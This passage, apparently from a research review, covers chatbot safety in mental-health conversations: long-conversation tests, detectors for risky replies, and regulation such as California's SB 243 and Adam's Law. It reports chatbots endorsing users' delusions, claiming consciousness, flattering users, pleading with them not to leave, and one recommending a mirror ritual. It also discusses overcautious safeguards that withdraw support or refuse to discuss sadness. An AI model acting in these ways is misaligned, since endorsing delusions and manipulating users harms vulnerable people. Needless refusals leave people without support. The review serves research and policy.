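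### Tests with long conversations

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how a long conversation history changes a chatbot's replies. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima, said it was becoming conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

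The researchers then tested five other models after giving them none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Each model treated any earlier replies as its own and answered a test message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

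| Model | Released | Risk score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o became much riskier with more conversation history, its risk score rising from 0.77 with none to 2.12 with all of it. It denied being conscious when it had no history but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. Grok was risky even with no history. When a user opened by describing a malevolent being in the mirror, it recommended driving an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards.

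Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the conversation history grew. The safer models often acknowledged mistakes in the earlier replies, so that a change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. Nicholls and colleagues generated only one answer for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and all the histories came from a single fictional user. But the gap between the safer models and the others was large.

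GPT-4o was also the least warm of the five models and praised the user only mildly, yet it readily accepted his delusions. (This was the original 2024 version, which flattered users less than some later ones.) A company could therefore remove most of a chatbot's flattery and affection without fixing its most dangerous behavior, accepting users' delusions.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from real users instead of a fictional one. They took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, then had newer models write the chatbot's reply for each excerpt. A language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

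Longer chat histories made several behaviours worse. Among replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-linked behaviour with longer histories, although its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had become safer in the test by Nicholls and colleagues.

The content of the histories may explain the difference. Lee's conversation shows an obvious and escalating delusion, which a model can treat as a warning, whereas hundreds of extra messages from a real log may be mundane. Models also tend to imitate earlier replies, but Moore and colleagues found that conversation length still had an effect after they accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

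### Whether newer models do better

Every model tested in DelusionEval endorsed delusions and flattered users less than the chatbots in the original conversations had. Part of this improvement arises because the researchers chose excerpts where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so even the same model would probably look better on a second attempt. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of replies in the original transcripts, most of which it had also written. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% with the 50.3% than with the 86.2%, and the improvement is still large.

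But progress was uneven. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate (32.3%) than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model's ranking also depends on the test. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test with simulated psychotic users, rated Claude Sonnet 4 the safest model it covered. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, the same model was one of four that never treated the user's messages as possible signs of illness.

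Models that recognised the user's illness did not always give useful advice. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as unwell from day 21 but never suggested stepping away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested this on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3. The researchers call its response premature, because the script begins with only mild odd experiences. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to combine strong emotional support with frequent advice to step away.

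The same model can behave differently from one product to another. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations between a simulated user and two models, half in ChatGPT and half through the API, the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the researchers retested one of the API connections two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Most safety tests use the API, so their results may not apply to the chatbot people use.

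In ChatGPT itself, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviour. It still flattered users and rarely pushed back.

Developers also publish their own results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025, on which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. It also reports that, on a set of difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

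According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, tests like the ones behind those percentages come closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. They typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. Outside experts found a smaller improvement in a different comparison. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

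System cards from 2026 show some steps backwards. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The company dealt with this largely by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for giving the decline little prominence under a reassuring headline, and notes that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable declines.

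Not all later releases improved clearly on their predecessors. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included user well-being. In September, it reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5, and again found that the claude.ai system prompt helped. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios.

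Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore mostly safer than GPT-4o, but a new model is not always safer than the one it replaces. A company can change a system prompt in a day, but the change protects only the people who use that product, so the fixes on claude.ai may never reach someone who uses the same model through another company's app.

### Why a better reply may not mean less harm

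In most of these tests, the chatbot's replies cannot help the user get better. Sterna and colleagues' simulated user sends the same message on day 20 whatever the chatbot wrote on day 19. Moore and colleagues score each new reply, discard it and return to the original log. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based 2,160 scenarios on 18 reported cases of harm, and their simulated users also deteriorate on a schedule, regardless of the replies. A language model graded each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, and rated 37% as making matters worse.

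A real person might react to a good reply in ways no script includes. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his suspicions about his neighbours may be symptoms and that he should see a doctor. He might make an appointment, or he might feel dismissed, open a more agreeable chatbot and avoid doctors altogether. A grader would give the reply the same high mark in both cases.

Better replies are still worthwhile because some advice, such as telling a user to stop taking medication, is dangerous whenever someone follows it. A chatbot that never gives this advice removes one source of harm. But Moore and colleagues warn that a strong score on their test does not show that a model is clinically safe.

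Besides checking a safer version's replies, a company could measure its effect on users by giving it to a random half of them a few weeks early, then comparing how often each group used the chatbot through the night or wrote about suicide. This would be easier to justify than exposing people to a chatbot known to be worse, because everyone would soon get the safer version. The company would also need to follow people who left for another product, since its own records would not include their later conversations.

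### Detectors and false alarms

Crisis referral and rerouting depend on software that detects when a conversation may be going wrong. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a company cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They propose detecting eight kinds of chatbot reply that could plausibly contribute to harm.

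In four of the eight, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user spy on someone.

The detector works in two stages. A statistical model that takes little compute screens every reply, and a language model examines only the ones that look suspicious. In a test on replies that a person had labelled, the detector achieved an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76, meaning that about 86% of its flags were correct and it caught about 76% of the replies it was looking for. The detector assesses only replies, so these figures don't measure how well it finds users at risk.

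Precision is also likely to be lower in ordinary use. The researchers wrote their test prompts to provoke the eight behaviours, and a detector's flags are less reliable when the behaviours are rarer. The detector flagged at least one behaviour in 1.5% of replies in a random sample of general conversations, compared with 14.9% in conversations from DelusionEval.

The flags in DelusionEval came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, for example, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. A run of flags may therefore be more informative than a single flag, which could come from a harmless joke, but Akpinar and colleagues have not shown that such runs predict harm to users. Role-play also caused difficulty because, in conversations from Replika, the language model often flagged stage directions, such as a hug written between asterisks, as possible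 claims to have a body.

In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested a detector that assesses the relationship between user and chatbot as a whole. After each message, a language model checked five times whether the user was forming a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. When it required all five checks to be positive, the detector caught all ten such conversations in a set of 30 and blocked none of the others. When it required only three, it also blocked six of the ten conversations in which the chatbot merely flattered the user.

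Claude wrote those 30 conversations and also judged them, which may have made the task easier. With only 20 harmless conversations, even a perfect result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The method processed about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

Even at a far lower rate, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when few users are at risk. Suppose that 700 of a million users are at risk, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 560 people, miss 140 and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

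A second check can remove many of the false alarms, but it also removes some correct flags. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 504 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain. About half of the flags are now correct, but the system misses 196 of the 700 people at risk instead of 140.

The right balance depends on what the company does with a flag. Showing a hotline number to 10,000 people who do not need it takes a moment of each person's attention. Alerting their families or locking their accounts could do serious harm, so a company should require much stronger evidence before doing either.

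Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a graduated approach, in which companies respond when signs of emotional overreliance recur and combine. In the companion chats they studied, 9.8% of users' messages showed such a sign, but most conversations contained at least one. A system that intervened at the first sign would interrupt most conversations, including many harmless ones.

### What safeguards can cost

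False alarms make later warnings less effective. Someone who has seen the same hotline message after a joke, a song lyric and a question about a novel may not read it when they need it.

Some safeguards also take away warmth that users value. Once Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 began responding to Sterna and colleagues' simulated user as someone who was ill, they offered almost no emotional support. A frightened person might take that as rejection. Claude Opus 4.5 gave much more support while still recommending outside help, so developers do not have to choose between the two. Poorly explained refusals can also upset people who ask for help.

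Detection intrudes on privacy because software has to analyse conversations that users may have kept from everyone else. Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, avoiding routine review by people, and keeping results no longer than necessary. They also warn against using flags to judge particular users. A company that followed this advice could learn that its model was claiming feelings more often, but it would need another system to decide which users should see a hotline number.

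Strict rules may also push people towards less careful products. Akpinar and colleagues cite this as a risk of suppressing harmful content outright. Losing these users could also mislead a company about whether its rules work. If 200 of 1,000 users in crisis left for an app without safeguards, the company would record a 20% fall in users in crisis even though nobody was better off.

A safeguard can also cut off support that someone depends on. A ban or a sudden change in a chatbot's personality could cause the kind of grief that some users felt when the companion app Soulmate closed. Companies can soften the loss by giving notice and reducing access gradually. Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lowered the limit in steps before ending their access to it.

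## Laws, regulators and professional guidance

Governments are turning many of companies' voluntary safeguards into legal duties. In the United States, most rules come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026. An earlier edition by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists 16 laws that governors in 15 states had signed, and California added another in September. Both parties support such laws. Democrats introduced 53% of the bills tracked in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46%.

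Many of these laws concern companion chatbots, but the term can cover more than companion apps. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243, applies to any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT plausibly falls within this definition, which matters because most people who confide in a chatbot seem to use a general assistant. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products.

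### Telling users they are talking to a machine

Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. New York's law requires the notice whether or not anyone would be misled, and companies must repeat it every three hours in a long conversation. The law came into force on 5 November 2025, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

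The most common duty is to tell users of any age that the chatbot is not human. By Gluck and Fryc's classification, 14 of the 16 laws require this, and seven of those require a reminder every three hours. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. The European Union's AI Act has a similar disclosure rule, in force since August 2026, except where it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine.

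The evidence for such notices is weak. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling an adviser as an AI did not reduce the effect of its flattery. A notice could still help someone who believes that a character is a real person, and it takes little effort to add.

### Responding to suicidal users

SB 243 allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The company must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such thoughts, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

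Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is reasonable beyond a referral. If a student writes "I can't do this any more" the night before an exam, for example, the law largely leaves the company to decide how to interpret it. Treating every such message as a warning will raise many false alarms, but waiting for an explicit statement will miss some people in danger.

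From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the office will publish the figures. A company's referrals may rise because more of its users are in distress, because its detector has become more sensitive, or because it has more users. The reports need not include how many people contacted a crisis service or what happened to them.

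### Protecting minors

In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill could unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It lets minors use companion chatbots but restricts how the chatbots treat them. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The table compares SB 243 with the new law, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

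| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Mostly from July 2027 |
| Minors covered | Those the company knows are minors | Those an age check identifies, or all users if the company does not check |
| Long sessions | Reminder to take a break every three hours | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Memory of past chats | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
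| Oversight | Annual report on crisis referrals | Risk assessments and independent audits |
| Who can sue | Anyone a violation injures | Certain public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |

Under SB 243, a company that never asks about age may have few users it knows are minors. Adam's Law removes that advantage and adds a duty for companies that find a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. They must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child at serious risk, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline.

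Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin. If so, California will have no mandatory break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

Before passing the bill, the legislature weakened it by dropping a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, an annual public report on the audits, and punitive damages (successive drafts on CalMatters, 2026). Companies must still undergo audits, but the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will be able to read a company's own safety policy but not the auditor's findings.

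New York's legislature has also passed a bill to ban companion features it considers unsafe for minors. As of summer 2026, Gluck and Fryc had not listed the bill as signed.

Congress has moved more slowly. By that summer, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human. Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Senators also introduced another two bipartisan bills. Sponsors of one, the SAFE KIDS Act, told Ripon Advance (2026) that it responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the other, which would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children. Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

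### The legal test for manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to show that a system used a prohibited technique, materially distorted behaviour, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. All three would be hard to prove against a companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "I need you!"

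The technique must be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The plea is a good candidate, but the company might argue that a user wrote the character, or that the model learned the tactic in training. These defences may fail. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, and according to the Act's preamble, a regulator need not prove an intention to cause harm. Internal messages showing that staff noticed the pleas and kept them would still make the case much easier to prove.

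The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a claim that leaving would hurt the chatbot kept people 26 seconds longer on average than a neutral goodbye did. People were randomly assigned, so the plea clearly changed what they did. It is less clear that the plea impaired their decisions, since many who kept writing were politely repeating that they had to go. A company's own comparison of two farewells among real users over months would be better evidence, but a regulator would have to obtain it.

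Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. If the plea kept someone chatting for an extra 26 seconds every night, they would lose less than three hours in a year. A regulator would need to find users who were affected far more than average, such as someone who stayed up until morning and became ill. It would also have to separate the effect of the pleas from the user's earlier loneliness and from everything else the chatbot wrote. The harm need not have happened yet, but showing that it is reasonably likely requires much the same evidence.

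A second ban in the Act covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could help when the user is 14, because the regulator would not have to prove that the technique was manipulative, though the requirements for distortion and significant harm would still apply. Loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability.

Adam's Law takes a more direct approach by requiring a company that allows minors to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". A prosecutor could point to transcripts in which the chatbot repeatedly pleads with users to keep chatting and ask what the company did to prevent this, without first proving that a child was harmed. The company could answer that its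 measures were reasonable even though some pleas got through. Adults get this protection only if the company treats all its users as children. Gluck and Fryc classify Washington's law as also addressing sycophancy.

China has written rules specifically for human-like chatbots. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft covering services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and designs that aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. It also required an easy way to exit and barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave, so a chatbot that pleaded with users to stay would be a problem whether or not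 it did significant harm. The government issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

### Chatbots as therapists

Illinois went furthest in restricting AI therapy. Its law, HB 1806, took effect in August 2025 and allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care.

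Deciding what counts as therapy is difficult. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. An app that offers a structured treatment for depression therefore faces the ban, while a general assistant that regularly discusses the same symptoms may avoid it by making no such claim. This could discourage structured tools such as the breakup app, which had some of the best results in trials. But people who believe a chatbot is a therapist may delay finding a real one.

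The American Psychological Association (APA) draws a similar line. In its November 2025 health advisory, it tells people not to use general chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. It asks companies to prevent unhealthy dependence, protect users' data and stop chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians. It also calls for randomised trials, long-term studies and training in AI for clinicians. The advisory has no legal force. In June 2026, Vaile Wright of the APA took part in a panel on regulating AI in mental health care. The panel was part of a series in which speakers discussed how unclear definitions and uneven evidence complicate such regulation, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

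### What the Federal Trade Commission has asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, create and approve characters, test for harm to children before and after release, inform parents, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots.

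The answers could reveal important facts that only the companies know, such as whether they chose a chatbot's farewell after a test showed that it kept people talking. But these inquiries can take years. The FTC ordered social media companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

In 2026 the FTC opened a separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency had issued subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation is closer to enforcement than the 2025 study, but public accounts do not show that psychological harm is its main subject.

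### A shared research agenda

Psychologists and campaigners have begun to organise the research that such rules need. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining a new coalition founded by the psychologist Zak Stein. The group, now called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

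- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure, a literature review that members will keep updating, and work with policy and public health organisations on safety tests. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the meeting, told NPR that in his survey of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state, roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

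Several of the conference's backers are campaigning organisations, and the coalition calls its literature review "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". A speaker from one of the conference's partner organisations declared a public health emergency. The trials and surveys do not go that far. The coalition also invites adults to describe significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use. Their accounts may reveal kinds of harm that researchers have missed, but not how common they are. The list has no separate area for benefits, though studies of relationships or emotion regulation could find them.

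SmarterArticles reports that a World Health Organization workshop of more than 30 specialists recommended treating generative AI, including products not designed for mental health, as a public mental health concern. In *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors called for comparative trials and standard safety tests of AI in mental health care. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines, to collect reports of psychological harm from AI. Such a scheme could reveal a cluster of similar cases soon after a company changes a model, though it would not prove causation.

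### Arguments over regulation

American courts have not decided whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and the case over Sewell Setzer's death settled before the question was resolved. A requirement to tell users that a chatbot is a machine should be easier to defend than a rule about what the chatbot may write. Under Adam's Law, for example, a company has to judge how much praise for a 15-year-old's poem is excessive. Supporters can answer that the law regulates the design of a product for children and does not restrict people's praise for one another.

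Age checks can put adults' privacy at risk as well as children's, particularly if a company asks for identity documents from people who also discuss their health or sexuality with its chatbot. California's approach reduces this risk by having the phone's operating system or app store pass the user's age bracket to the company, but the bracket may be wrong if someone enters a false age when setting up the device. A company can avoid checking ages by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then face the time limits until the company knew their age.

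Parental controls raise a different privacy problem, because a teenager may be confiding in a chatbot about a parent. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that Congress should not impose a single approach on all families. Adam's Law partly addresses the privacy problem by letting a company offer a helpline instead of alerting a parent.

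Restrictions could also take away some people's only source of support. Most young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice say it helps, and many tell nobody else. Adam's Law requires companies to take measures against chatbots encouraging minors to rely on them for emotional support, and a cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness at all. A teenager on a six-month waiting list for therapy might then lose the only place they felt able to talk. The law does not require such refusals, and a chatbot could listen while encouraging the teenager to tell an adult.

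Some critics think legislators are repeating the mistakes of social media regulation. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective, and that differing state laws will burden companies without protecting children. She favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Former US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy drew a different lesson from social media, arguing at the coalition's conference that research and policy must move faster together to avoid repeating what happened.

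Some rules go beyond the evidence. No trial has shown that a one-hour limit is safer than a two-hour limit, or that a reminder every three hours changes users' behavior. Researchers have run experiments on chatbots that flatter users or plead with them not to leave, but adults in most states have little specific protection from either practice. It is reasonable to require cheap safeguards before the evidence is complete, especially against suicide, but expensive or intrusive ones need stronger evidence.

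Little public information exists on whether companies comply with the new laws, and there is no clear evidence yet that any of these laws has improved mental health. California's first crisis-referral reports are not due until July 2027. In one of the few penalties against a companion company, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 under older privacy law, partly for failing to check users' ages.

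Researchers could use the differences between states, which Ambrose criticises, to measure the laws' effects. They could compare how late at night teenagers use chatbots in states with hourly reminders and in similar states without them, before and after each law takes effect. This would work only if companies applied the rules state by state. If a company gave every American teenager the strictest version to simplify compliance, researchers would have no comparison group.
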